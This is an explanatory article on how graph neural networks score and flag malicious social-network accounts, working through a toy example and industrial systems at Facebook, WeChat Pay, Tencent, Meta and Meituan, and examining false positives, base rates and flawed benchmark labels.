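# Graph neural networks that flag malicious accounts on social networks, and why their decisions need explanations

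## What does a graph neural network compute about an account?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that scores an item in a network using the features of that item and of the items around it. The network can be almost any set of linked items. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) gives molecules, roads and social networks as examples, and mentions that Google Maps uses a GNN to estimate travel times. On social platforms, GNNs can be used to detect malicious accounts, meaning fake, automated, fraudulent or abusive ones. *HW-GNN* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes GNNs as the mainstream approach to detecting social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. A GNN can flag a person largely because of whom they are connected to, so the reason for its decision matters to both the reviewer who has to check it and the person flagged.

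### Accounts, ties and features

A GNN treats a social network as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each account is a node, and each recorded link between two accounts, such as a follow, a message or a shared device, is an edge, or tie. An account's neighbours are the accounts at the other end of its ties. Some ties run one way, such as a follow, and others are mutual, such as a friendship.

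Every account also has features, a list of numbers that describe it. The survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) groups these into profile details such as the username and account age, the content the account posts, measures of its position in the network, and private data such as IP addresses. The task is to turn the graph and the features into one number per account. Liu and colleagues write this as a function that takes the whole network and returns a value between 0 and 1 for every user, where 1 means "bot".

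A list of friends has no natural order, so the model must return the same answer whatever order the platform stores it in. Most GNNs meet this requirement by adding the neighbours' numbers, averaging them or taking the largest.

### One round of message passing

A graph neural network represents each account as a list of numbers, which starts as the account's features. Message passing updates this representation with information from the account's neighbours. Each neighbour sends a message computed from its own current representation, the model pools the messages, and an update function combines the result with the account's current representation. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out this general scheme and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it.

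The easiest version to follow takes an average. For an account $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ and current representation $h_v$, the pooled value is

$$m_v = \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\Big(h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

The "plus one" counts the account itself. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) writes the mean in this form, which comes from GraphSAGE, a model that Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. A real model then multiplies $m_v$ by a matrix of learned weights and applies a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the account's new representation.

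An invented network of four accounts shows the arithmetic. Account T has ties to A, B and C. Each account has a single feature, a suspicion value between 0 and 1 that some earlier system derived from the account's own behaviour: 0.2 for T, 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C. The model averages T with its neighbours:

$$m_T = \frac{0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1}{4} = 0.50$$

It then turns the average into a score with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

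$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(m_T - 0.4)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

The score is one half when the average is 0.4, and the 10 sets how steeply the score rises around that point. A model flags an account when the account's score passes a set threshold. T's score passes the threshold used here, 0.70, so the model flags T.

Without its ties, T would score only 0.12, the result of putting its own value of 0.2 through the same curve, which is far below the threshold. A and B supply 0.425 of the 0.50 average, while T's own behaviour supplies 0.05. Treating an account as malicious because of its ties rather than its own conduct is usually called guilt by association. The calculation doesn't show whether T is malicious. T may be a well-disguised member of A and B's ring, or someone who accepted two bad friend requests.

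### Sums, averages and weights

Averaging is a choice, and other choices give T a different number. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, use a sum:

$$m_v = (1+\varepsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small adjustable number that sets how much the account's own value counts, and a small neural network processes the total. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, weight each message by how connected both ends of the tie are:

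$$m_v = \frac{h_v}{d_v} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_v\, d_u}}$$

where $d$ is an account's number of ties plus one. This is the degree-normalised version, "degree" being the technical word for the number of ties. It shrinks the message from a heavily connected neighbour. If T had a tie to a celebrity with 9,999 ties, that message would get a weight of 0.005, against about 0.35 for a neighbour whose only tie is to T.

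If $\varepsilon$ is zero and A, B and C are each tied only to T, the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Weight on T's own value | Weight on each neighbour | Pooled value for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Degree-normalised | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

These pooled values cannot all go through the same logistic curve, since a model built on sums would learn a different midpoint and slope. The more important difference is how much information each version keeps. Xu and colleagues proved that a sum, with suitable functions around it, can distinguish any two collections of neighbours, up to a fixed size and for features drawn from a countable set. An average over the neighbours keeps only the proportions. An account with one suspicious and one ordinary neighbour gets the same neighbour average as an account with fifty of each, though most investigators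 would want to know about the fifty. But with a sum, twenty harmless neighbours at 0.1 each add up to 2.0, the same as T's total, so the later layers have to learn not to treat an account as suspicious just because it has many neighbours.

The sum does well in practice on many networks. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compared variants of Xu and colleagues' model on 22 benchmark datasets and found the sum most accurate on 13, the maximum on 8 and the mean on 1. The mean also did worse on dense friendship networks. These were general benchmarks, so the ranking may not hold for a particular platform's data, and Xu and colleagues expect the mean to do well where features are rich and proportions are informative. The choice can also depend on what the model is meant to detect. At the payment company Alipay, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious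 Account Detection*, chose the sum because the number of accounts gathered around one device was part of what they wanted to detect.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that one formula covers all of these versions. It multiplies each message by a coefficient, then pools the results with an operation such as a sum or a mean. Under the sum the coefficient is always 1, so one tie's contribution to the pool does not depend on the others. Under the mean and the degree-normalised version, adding or removing a tie changes how much the other ties count. This complicates the work of explainers, the methods that report which ties a decision rested on.

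### More rounds

After one round, T's representation reflects its direct neighbours. In a second round, A's message to T includes what A received from its own neighbours in the first, so T's representation now also reflects accounts two steps away. After $k$ rounds, an account's representation draws on all accounts within $k$ steps.

In the four-account example, a second round of averaging can change the outcome. We again assume that A, B and C have no other ties. After one round, A is at 0.55, B at 0.50 and C at 0.15, because averaging with T's low value has lowered A and B. A second round gives T (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.425, which the same logistic curve converts to a score of 0.56. T drops below the threshold even though no account has done anything new. A real two-round model would also learn new constants, so this comparison only illustrates the mechanism. The running example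 stays with one round and the score of 0.73.

In a network where everyone has 200 ties, two steps from an account can reach 40,000 others. Hamilton and colleagues limit the computation by randomly sampling neighbours, 25 in one round and 10 in the other, and they report good results from two rounds. An account's score can therefore depend a little on which neighbours the sample includes.

### Where the numbers come from

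In the toy model the constants 10 and 0.4 came from nowhere. In a real one, training sets them, along with thousands or millions of other weights. The platform or research team starts with accounts whose status it believes it knows, labelled 1 for malicious and 0 for genuine. The model scores them, and a loss function measures how wrong the scores are. A common choice is cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_{v \text{ labelled}} \big[\, y_v \ln s_v + (1-y_v)\ln(1-s_v) \,\big]$$

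where $y_v$ is the label and $s_v$ the score. If T's label is "malicious", its score of 0.73 adds 0.31 to the loss. If the label is "genuine", the same score adds 1.31. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this many times.

A graph neural network can be trained with few labels. Kipf and Welling trained theirs on citation networks with 20 labelled documents per class. In the largest network, the labelled documents made up 0.3% of the 19,717 total. The unlabelled documents still contributed to training because their features passed along citation links to the labelled ones. Hamilton and colleagues added the ability to score accounts created after training ended, which a platform can hardly do without. Their model can do this because it learns a general rule for combining features and stores nothing specific to any one account.

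A trained model also learns the errors in its labels. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe research that labeled accounts as fake if they were deleted after a certain period and as real if they were still active. They call this assumption flawed because real people close accounts and convincing fakes survive. Platforms are better placed to label accounts. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg reported in *Friend or Faux* (2020) that Facebook had high-confidence labels for a majority of its active users, though typically only for those who had been active for at least several weeks.

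### Why look at ties at all

Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025), in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, point out that large language models now let bots easily produce human-like profile data and text, which weakens any detector that relies only on those. Connections between accounts are harder to fake, because a fake account can send a friend request to anyone but the recipient decides whether to accept it. At Alipay, Liu and colleagues found that malicious accounts were concentrated on a small number of devices, since devices cost money, and tended to be active in short bursts.

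The protection is weaker on platforms where one account can follow another without its consent. A fake account can follow anyone, though it cannot make them follow back. If malicious accounts follow a stranger, a model that ignores the direction of ties, as Kipf and Welling's does with citations, would count them among the stranger's neighbours.

From the difficulty of winning real friends, many detection methods infer that malicious accounts end up tied mostly to one another. The general tendency of like to connect with like is called homophily, and the usual measure is the share of ties that join two accounts with the same label:

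$$\text{homophily} = \frac{\text{ties between same-label accounts}}{\text{all ties}}$$

When malicious accounts are rare, this ratio can be high even if they don't cluster. If 1% of accounts are malicious and ties form at random, about 98% of ties still join two accounts of the same kind, nearly always two genuine ones.

Fake accounts do not always connect mainly to each other. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a large study of Renren, a Chinese social network, where fake accounts were often part of communities of real users. The model in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) allows for new fake accounts that would rather send friend requests to real users than to other fakes. Breuer and colleagues found that many fake accounts on Facebook rarely or never had a request rejected. Acceptance helped distinguish real from fake senders mainly for certain recipients.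 Over a third of users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept requests from one kind of sender as from the other.

The averaging that exposes T can also hide a fake account with many genuine friends. In the toy model, an account with A's suspicion value of 0.9 scores 0.99 by itself. With nine neighbours like C, its average falls to 0.18 and its score to 0.10.

### What a flag is, and how to count mistakes

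An account is flagged when its score crosses a threshold chosen by the platform. If the threshold were 0.75 instead of 0.70, T would not be flagged. Flagging is separate from enforcement, such as limiting, suspending or deleting the account, and a human reviewer or a further rule may determine whether enforcement follows.

A false positive is an innocent account that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 20 are malicious, and its model flags 25 accounts, 15 of them correctly. Precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and there are 10 false positives. The false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that the model flags, is 10 out of 980, or about 1%. That sounds much better than 60% precision, but it describes the same 10 mistakes. Accuracy, the share of all accounts that the model classifies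 correctly, is 98.5%. Ran and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. In this example, a model that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

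## How do platforms use graph models to find and act against malicious accounts?

The four-account example has one kind of tie and one threshold. A real platform records many kinds of tie between hundreds of millions of accounts. Before it suspends anyone, it has to choose which records count as ties, decide how much weight to give each kind, score the accounts and pick one of several possible responses.

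### Building the network

Some detection systems link accounts through follows, friendships and mentions. Others link accounts that share an IP address, phone number or device, which helps at registration, before an account has any friends. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe one such system, Ianus. It estimates how likely two new accounts are to belong to the same cluster of fakes, based on what they have in common and on oddities such as a late-night sign-up. It uses that estimate as the weight of the link between them. Fake accounts then tend to form dense clusters, while real ones have few links.

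A shared device is weak evidence by itself that accounts are malicious, because family members also share devices, as He and Loh (2026) of the ride-hailing and delivery company Grab note in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*.

The network can include things other than accounts. Facebook's network includes groups, photos, devices and IP addresses, and the same person can connect to a group as its administrator, as a member or by commenting on a post. At WeChat Pay, the payment service of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, the ties are transactions. In the games business of Tencent, WeChat's owner, each game measures how close two players are by combining their joint sessions, gifts and chats into a value between 0 and 1 (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, *LPS-GNN*, 2025). A common account system joins players from more than 30 games into one network of 867 million accounts and 114 billion ties.

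Models can also use the timing of interactions. *TIES* (Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner, 2019) describes a model built at Facebook. Because friendships and group memberships change slowly, the model summarises them in one list of numbers per account. It then processes the account's recent interactions in order, along with the time between them, and treats sending a friend request and receiving one as different actions.

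### Weighting the ties

A weighted average extends the calculation for account T:

$$m_v = \frac{h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} w_{uv}\, h_u}{1 + \sum_{u \in N(v)} w_{uv}}$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the tie between $u$ and $v$. Suppose T exchanges messages with C, and that tie has a weight of 1. If A and B merely follow T, a platform might give each of those ties a weight of 0.2. T's average is then 0.27 and its score 0.21, well below the threshold of 0.70. If A and B instead log in from T's phone, the weight might be 2, which raises the average to 0.62 and the score to 0.90. The suspicion values are the same in both cases.

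Designers can set such weights by rule, as Tencent's games do, or let training find them. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took the second route in *Grad*, a fraud detector for WeChat Pay. Their model processes each kind of tie separately and adds up the results:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{r} \omega_r \, f(V, R_r)$$

where $V$ is the set of accounts, $R_r$ is the network formed by ties of kind $r$, and $\omega_r$ is a learned weight. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malicious account above a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. On their larger WeChat Pay dataset, the model's AUC was 94.3% with this weighted combination and 86.2% without it.

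Weights can also differ between neighbours joined by the same kind of tie. Some models use attention, which computes how much each neighbour should count. TrustGCN starts short random walks from accounts known to be real, and gives less weight to neighbours that the walks rarely reach. MDGCN learns separate weights for incoming, outgoing and mutual ties. This helps it avoid wrongly flagging a stranger whom malicious accounts follow, because it can learn that an incoming follow is weak evidence about the person who receives it.

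### Malicious accounts with ordinary neighbours

As in the toy model, averaging can hide a malicious account among genuine friends. This problem arises more generally under heterophily, the opposite of homophily, where ties tend to join accounts of different kinds. Fraudsters can also hide by behaving like ordinary users most of the time. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between fraudulent and genuine users at 83.2% on WeChat Pay, compared with 41.8% in a widely used Amazon dataset.

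One remedy is to compare an account with its neighbours instead of blending it into them. Part of Grad does this by subtraction:

$$h_v' = \sigma\big(W\,(h_v - \text{mean of neighbours})\big)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The hidden account in the toy model has a value of 0.9 and neighbours at 0.1, so the difference is 0.8. For an ordinary user among ordinary users it is zero. For T it is 0.2 minus 0.6, or −0.4, because T's own behaviour is less suspicious than its neighbours'. If the weight is positive and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, T gets the same output as an ordinary user.

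Subtraction has a drawback, since a ring whose members all behave alike also produces differences near zero. Grad's final detector therefore applies several filters, which respond to different degrees of contrast between an account and the accounts around it.

Grad also changes the network. It first shuffles the accounts into random groups of 32, which separates fraudsters from the neighbours they chose. It uses expert labels to learn representations that place accounts with the same label close together. A diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, then creates new ties within the groups and is guided to favour links between accounts with similar representations. The detector uses both the original and generated ties.

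Without the generated ties, the AUC on the larger WeChat Pay dataset falls from 94.3% to 77.1%. But these ties don't represent actual payments, so a reviewer who asks why the model flagged someone could get an explanation based partly on links that aren't in the platform's records.

In a live test at WeChat Pay, Grad reached an AUC of 93.3%, against 80.3% for the better of two graph models already in use. On the platform, blacklists and fixed rules first check every user and block anyone who matches. Grad then scores the rest, and experts review the high-risk accounts. The results become new training data.

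### Deep Entity Classification at Facebook

Facebook's system tied an account's score less directly to the account's own conduct. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that had by then run for more than two years to find abusive accounts that earlier checks had missed.

The system relies on deep features, which are statistics about the things linked to an account, such as the average age of the account's friends or the number of accounts that use the same device. It computes more than 20,000 of them per account, reaching about two steps into the network. Each statistic uses at most 50 linked items. If there are more, the system samples 50 at random, and it draws a new sample every time it rescores the account.

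The designers left out direct features, such as the account's own age or country. In an experimental spam model, whether someone had posted a link became the dominant feature, and the model classified almost everyone who posted links as abusive. Direct features are also the easiest for an attacker to change. An account's own behavior still counts, but only through linked items such as its posts. In the four-account example, leaving out direct features is like dropping T's value of 0.2 and averaging only A, B and C, which raises the average to 0.60 and the score to 0.88.

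Training has two stages. First, an ordinary neural network learns from over 30 million accounts marked as abusive by rules, user reports and other detection systems, along with a large sample of accounts presumed genuine. It compresses the deep features into 32 numbers. A set of small decision trees then learns from those numbers and 240,000 labels from human reviewers.

Deep Entity Classification resembles a GNN because information from an account's neighbours and their neighbours determines its score. But a GNN learns how to combine its neighbours' representations, while Deep Entity Classification applies fixed statistics, such as the mean, maximum and 25th percentile, and learns only how to use the results.

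To measure the system's effect, Facebook's reviewers labelled a random sample of 20,000 users every day for a month. On average, 3.8% of accounts on the platform were abusive. Without the system, the share would have been an estimated 5.2%, so the system reduced abusive accounts by 27%. This estimate adds back the accounts that the system had removed and assumes that no other defence would have caught them later. Reviewers also checked samples of flagged accounts, and precision stayed at 97% or higher throughout the month.

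Facebook acted against accounts that the system classified as abusive. Their owners could complete a challenge or ask for a human review, and the outcomes of appeals became new training labels. Xu, Goossen and colleagues considered whether a ring could get a genuine user flagged by befriending them. They argued that one bad tie would not be enough and that the ring would have to deceive the user many times. They also listed poor interpretability as a limitation, because the compression into 32 numbers makes it hard to tell why the system made a decision.

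### Newer systems at Tencent and elsewhere

Message passing over billions of ties needs a lot of memory. To run a standard GNN at that scale, Cheng and colleagues cut Tencent's games network into thousands of pieces and trained on one piece at a time. This way, a single graphics processor can handle the network's 114 billion ties in about 10 hours.

The cuts remove many ties from the calculation. On a test network of 5.9 billion ties, they removed 93%. The model receives a summary of where each piece sits in the whole network, which restores some of the context. But two players can still have a tie in the company's records that did not directly affect either player's score.

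Tencent tested the system on finding fraudulent players in a network of 324 million accounts. Its precision was 21.8%, compared with 19.5% for a neural network that did not use the graph. The paper's headline gain of 11.94% is relative, and the absolute gain is 2.3 percentage points. Nearly four in five of the accounts the system flagged were not confirmed as fraudulent. It might help decide which accounts to investigate, but precision that low could not justify automatic bans.

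Other companies have published less about account abuse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *GiGL* that GNNs support spam and abuse detection at Snapchat, where networks routinely have 10 to 50 billion ties. But the launches they count are in friend recommendation, content recommendation and advertising.

*Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026) describes a graph model that Tencent's payment service uses for a different purpose, predicting credit risk from data that include trade history and social interactions. The model can score a million users in 2.78 seconds, so speed need not prevent a platform from scoring all its users regularly.

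### Do GNNs beat simpler models?

Information about an account's connections helps platforms detect abuse. Facebook compared Deep Entity Classification, which uses this information, with decision trees that used only an account's own behaviour. The trees could not reach 95% precision at any threshold. At that precision, Deep Entity Classification found half of the abusive accounts in a test set of hard cases.

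At Tencent, Cheng and colleagues gave a standard decision-tree model the representations their GNN computed. The trees' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious accounts found, rose from 0.64 to 0.85.

It is less clear that message passing is the best way to use that information. Yang and colleagues tested many models on five datasets, and some of the AUC figures are below.

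| Model | Amazon | YelpChi | BlogCatalog | WeChat Pay, small | WeChat Pay, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.8 | 81.3 | 67.1 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| Kipf and Welling's GNN | 85.3 | 60.3 | 88.1 | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 95.9 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| BWGNN | 97.3 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 90.8 | 86.9 |
| Grad | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 92.0 | 94.3 |

A support vector machine, an older type of classifier with no message passing, beat Kipf and Welling's GNN on four of the five datasets, and by more than ten points on the larger WeChat Pay set. On that set, BWGNN, a GNN with filters designed to catch anomalies, was only 0.4 points ahead of the support vector machine. Grad was well ahead, though its designers ran the comparison. The support vector machine may also benefit from some network information, because payment companies typically build a user's features from records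 that include whom the user paid.

A fairer test would give decision trees the average features of each account's neighbours, then compare the trees with a GNN on the same accounts. None of the papers on Grad, LPS-GNN and Deep Entity Classification reports such a test. The closest evidence is a remark by Xu, Goossen and colleagues that their early experiments suggested GNNs perform better but need much more computation to train.

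The two approaches can also be combined. *ALETHEIA* (2025), a system that looks for influence campaigns on Reddit and X, computes measures of each account's network position and feeds them to a GNN. Its dataset described only the troll accounts, so without those measures all other accounts would have had identical inputs.

Some problems may not need a trained model at all. Promotion abuse, in which many fake customers claim discounts, has to pass through a limited number of merchants. He and Loh start from a weak signal of abuse on each account and look for merchants where it is unusually common. Leaving out a step that steadies the figures for small merchants, the measure is a standard one:

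$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

$p$ is the share of all users with the signal, $\hat{p}$ is the share among one merchant's customers, and $n$ is the number of those customers. If 2% of all users have the signal and 30 of a merchant's 100 customers do, $z$ is 20. In a test on a past incident at Grab, the signal alone had a precision of 16%. Adding a threshold of 10 on $z$ raised precision to more than 91%, and the method found more than 99% of the known fraudsters. He and Loh argue that graph models are costly to build and depend on labelled examples, but they do not report a direct comparison with one.

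A reviewer can check such a result by counting customers, which is much easier than tracing a score through a neural network. The result is still partly guilt by association, because much of the evidence against an account comes from other customers of the same merchant.

### From a score to an action

Once a model flags an account, the platform has to choose a response. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied this choice in *Predictive Response Optimization*. Their system dealt with scraping, the automated collection of data from the platform. They do not describe its classifiers as graph models, but the method could use scores from any kind of model.

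Several classifiers gave each account a score between 0 and 1. For each classifier, Meta used human-labelled examples to find the threshold that gave 90% precision. About 1.09 million Instagram accounts passed at least one threshold and entered the trial. If exactly 90% of them were flagged correctly, roughly 109,000 would have been innocent.

Before the trial, Instagram disabled one of these accounts if its highest score passed a further threshold, and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rule also considered the account's age and history, and sent some users through a recovery process for hacked accounts. The new system could respond in more ways on both platforms. It could disable the account temporarily, start the recovery process, log the user out of every session, allow only one session at a time, end only the suspicious session, or do nothing. On Instagram it could also show a warning,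 send a code by text message or present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

For each account and each possible response, the system predicts how much abuse would follow and how much a genuine user would lose. It then favours the response with the lowest total:

$$\text{total}(a) = \text{abuse}(a) + w \cdot \text{cost}(a)$$

The weight $w$ sets how many units of abuse the platform will accept to avoid one unit of harm to genuine use. As an invented example, suppose the platform suspects T of posting spam. The system predicts that, compared with doing nothing, disabling T would prevent 4 spam posts and block 2 genuine ones, while a CAPTCHA would prevent 3 spam posts and block 0.2 genuine ones. The system chooses the action with the lower total. With $w$ at 1, the totals are −2.0 for disabling and −2.8 for the CAPTCHA, so T gets the CAPTCHA. With $w$ at 0.1,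 they are −3.8 and −2.98, so the system disables T.

Meta's system regularly adjusts the weights, using the previous day's data, to keep the costs within a budget set by the company. It also adds some randomness to its choices to keep learning how well each response works. The response a person receives can therefore depend on the company's current budget and on chance, as well as on what the person did. A full explanation of why someone lost access would have to cover why the system chose that response, as well as why it flagged the account.

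Meta ran the trials in 2023, assigning flagged accounts at random to the old rules or the new system. On Instagram, the new system reduced scraping by 59% over two weeks. On Facebook, it reduced scraping by 4.5%. Wilson and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to Facebook's better starting rules and to having spent less effort tuning the system there.

They report no harm to users on either platform, but their measures were coarse. They counted the days on which accounts were active and the days on which users filed bug reports. Most accounts in the trial were probably automated, so average activity reveals little about the innocent minority. Bug reports were rare, at fewer than three per thousand accounts. On Instagram they rose by 12%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

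Two other episodes show more directly how mistakes reached users. In one, Meta saw signs that the system was too harsh on people using Instagram in a mobile browser, so it made the system count lost activity there as a harm. Days active in the mobile browser then rose by 68%, while scraping fell by 12%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. In the other, a software bug trapped some users in an identity check that asked for photos of their face. The system stopped choosing that check two days after the bug was observed, once the new data included the harm to those users.

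## How often are these flags wrong, and why?

Malicious accounts are rare on most platforms, and that alone can make most flags wrong. On a platform with a million accounts, 1% of them malicious, a model that catches 80% of the malicious accounts would make 8,000 correct flags. If it also flagged 1% of the 990,000 innocent accounts, it would add 9,900 wrong ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would then be 8,000 out of 17,900, or 45%. If the model flagged only 0.1% of innocent accounts, it would make 990 wrong flags and precision would rise to 89%.

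The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of accounts that are malicious (the base rate), $r$ is the share of those that the model catches, and $f$ is the false-positive rate. To reach the 90% precision at which Meta set its scraping thresholds, the model in this example could flag at most about 890 innocent accounts, or 0.09% of them.

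Research results often look better than this because test datasets contain a far higher share of malicious accounts than a real platform does. TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 are collections of Twitter accounts that researchers use to test graph models. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) report in *TwiBot-22* that bots make up 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 and 14% in TwiBot-22. The table shows the precision of a model that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of genuine accounts, at each base rate.

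| Accounts | Share that are bots | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 56% | 91% |
| TwiBot-22 | 14% | 57% |
| Platform in the example above | 1% | 7% |

### Labels

Computing precision requires knowing which accounts are malicious, and the labels that researchers and platforms use contain errors. If a platform wrongly suspended an account and never restored it, labels based on past suspensions will mark that account as malicious, and a model trained on them can learn to flag others like it. If the test data use the same labels, the repeated mistake counts as a correct flag.

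Many research datasets rely instead on people who look at a profile and decide whether a person or a bot runs it. For *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), 315 annotators each judged 1,000 accounts, plus 20 whose status the researchers already knew. The 300 annotators who passed the check averaged 94% accuracy on the known accounts, which may have been easier to judge than most. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

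Accuracy also depends on who is judging. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots that adapted to avoid detection. Participants reported the accounts they suspected. Native English speakers reached an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.15 for other participants, and people aged 35 or over reached 0.57, compared with 0.34 for younger ones. Only 86 people took an active part. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that native speakers may have done better because they were more familiar with American policy, which the bots discussed.

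Some labelling errors are systematic. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that annotators tend to see accounts with opposing opinions as bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that raters expect far more bots than there are and have too narrow an idea of how ordinary people behave on Twitter. Both errors lead to real people being labelled as bots in the training data.

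### The TwiBot datasets and their critics

*TwiBot-20* (2021) used five crowd annotators to judge each account. It treated every account that Twitter had verified as genuine and discarded accounts on which the annotators could not reach a consensus. Both choices make the test easier than the real task, because a detector can label verified accounts correctly just by checking their verification status, and the disputed accounts are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

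Hays and colleagues showed how much accuracy this shortcut gives. Checking only whether an account is verified classifies 82% of TwiBot-20's test accounts correctly, five points below the best model they found. But the rule flags people badly. It catches every bot, because no verified account is labeled a bot, yet its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of genuine accounts cleared, was 80%. It must therefore have cleared only about 60% of genuine accounts and flagged the rest. If 1% of accounts were bots, only about 2.5% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

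Other datasets have similar shortcuts. In Cresci-2017, one of the most widely used, the word "earthquake" in an account's posts separates people from bots with 98% accuracy, because the genuine accounts came from a project on natural disasters. Hays and colleagues also trained a model on all their datasets except TwiBot-20, then tested it on TwiBot-20, where its accuracy was 52%. That model used only simple counts, such as followers and posts, so the test doesn't show whether a graph model would have done better.

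Feng and colleagues built TwiBot-22 partly to fix the weak labels. Bot-detection experts judged 1,000 accounts, with five experts assigned to each. The team then labelled the rest of the million accounts by combining eight hand-written rules with seven models trained on those judgements. The final labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of the accounts set aside for testing, though there were only 200 of these. If that rate holds across the dataset, about 95,000 labels are wrong, compared with about 140,000 accounts labelled as bots.

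Three of the seven models used to label TwiBot-22 were graph neural networks, so a test on it partly measures how well a new graph model agrees with older ones. Feng and colleagues compared 35 methods and found that the five most accurate were all graph-based. The best, BotRGCN, had an accuracy of 79.7% and an F1 score of 57.5%. Without the ties between accounts, its F1 score fell to 41.2%. This is good evidence that ties help, although the labelling method may account for some of the gap.

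### Innocent accounts among malicious ones

The most detailed public account of why a graph model flags innocent people comes from e-commerce. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies promotion abuse at Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users. Organisers there recruit people to buy discounted goods for resale, or to place orders that earn a local store cashback. The graph links two customers if they buy the same product on the same day and also share something else, such as the store, the delivery details or the promotion.

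PromoGuardian starts every customer with identical features, so only their ties can distinguish them. It marks the 1.2% of customers with the most anomalous patterns as "seeds", then also flags customers whose connection to a seed is strong enough. This is close to guilt by association by design. Trained on one week of Meituan data and tested on another, PromoGuardian had a precision of 91% and found 70% of fraudsters. FRAUDAR, an older method that looks for unusually dense clusters, had a precision of 47%. Many of its false positives came from popular products and legitimate dealers.

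The 91% combines two different results. Among customers who already had a label, PromoGuardian made 65,006 correct flags and 356 wrong ones, a precision of 99.5%. Among customers without a label, it made an estimated 20,979 correct flags and 8,075 wrong ones, a precision of 72%. Meituan's staff produced the second estimate by checking customers in 100 groups by hand. The labelled customers were probably an easier test, because some of the "normal" ones were people Li and colleagues chose for having made at least ten purchases at stores with no record of fraud. Few of those customers would have had suspicious neighbours.

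Li and colleagues examined the ten stores with the most wrongly flagged customers. All ten had real fraud during the test period, and the innocent customers had shopped there too. Of these customers, 92% had bought the kinds of goods that fraudsters were targeting, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases.

The four-account example suggests that light users might be wrongly flagged more often, because they have few ordinary ties to offset a couple of suspicious ones. Account T scores 0.73 with three neighbours, two of them suspicious. If T had two more friends, both ordinary accounts with a value of 0.1, the average would fall from 0.50 to 0.37 and the score to 0.42, well below the threshold.

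False positives caused by ties to malicious accounts also affect some people much more than others, and an average rate hides this. Suppose that on the platform of a million accounts, 10,000 innocent people have ties to a malicious ring and receive 600 of the 990 wrong flags. Their false-positive rate is then 6%, while everyone else's is 0.04%.

Most of the wrongly flagged customers at Meituan faced no penalty, because the platform applies a second set of rules before it acts. These rules are based mainly on how often a customer buys and how much they spend, whereas the graph model made little use of the customer's own behavior. When Li and colleagues applied the rules to the false positives, 479 were rated medium-risk, which they considered acceptable.

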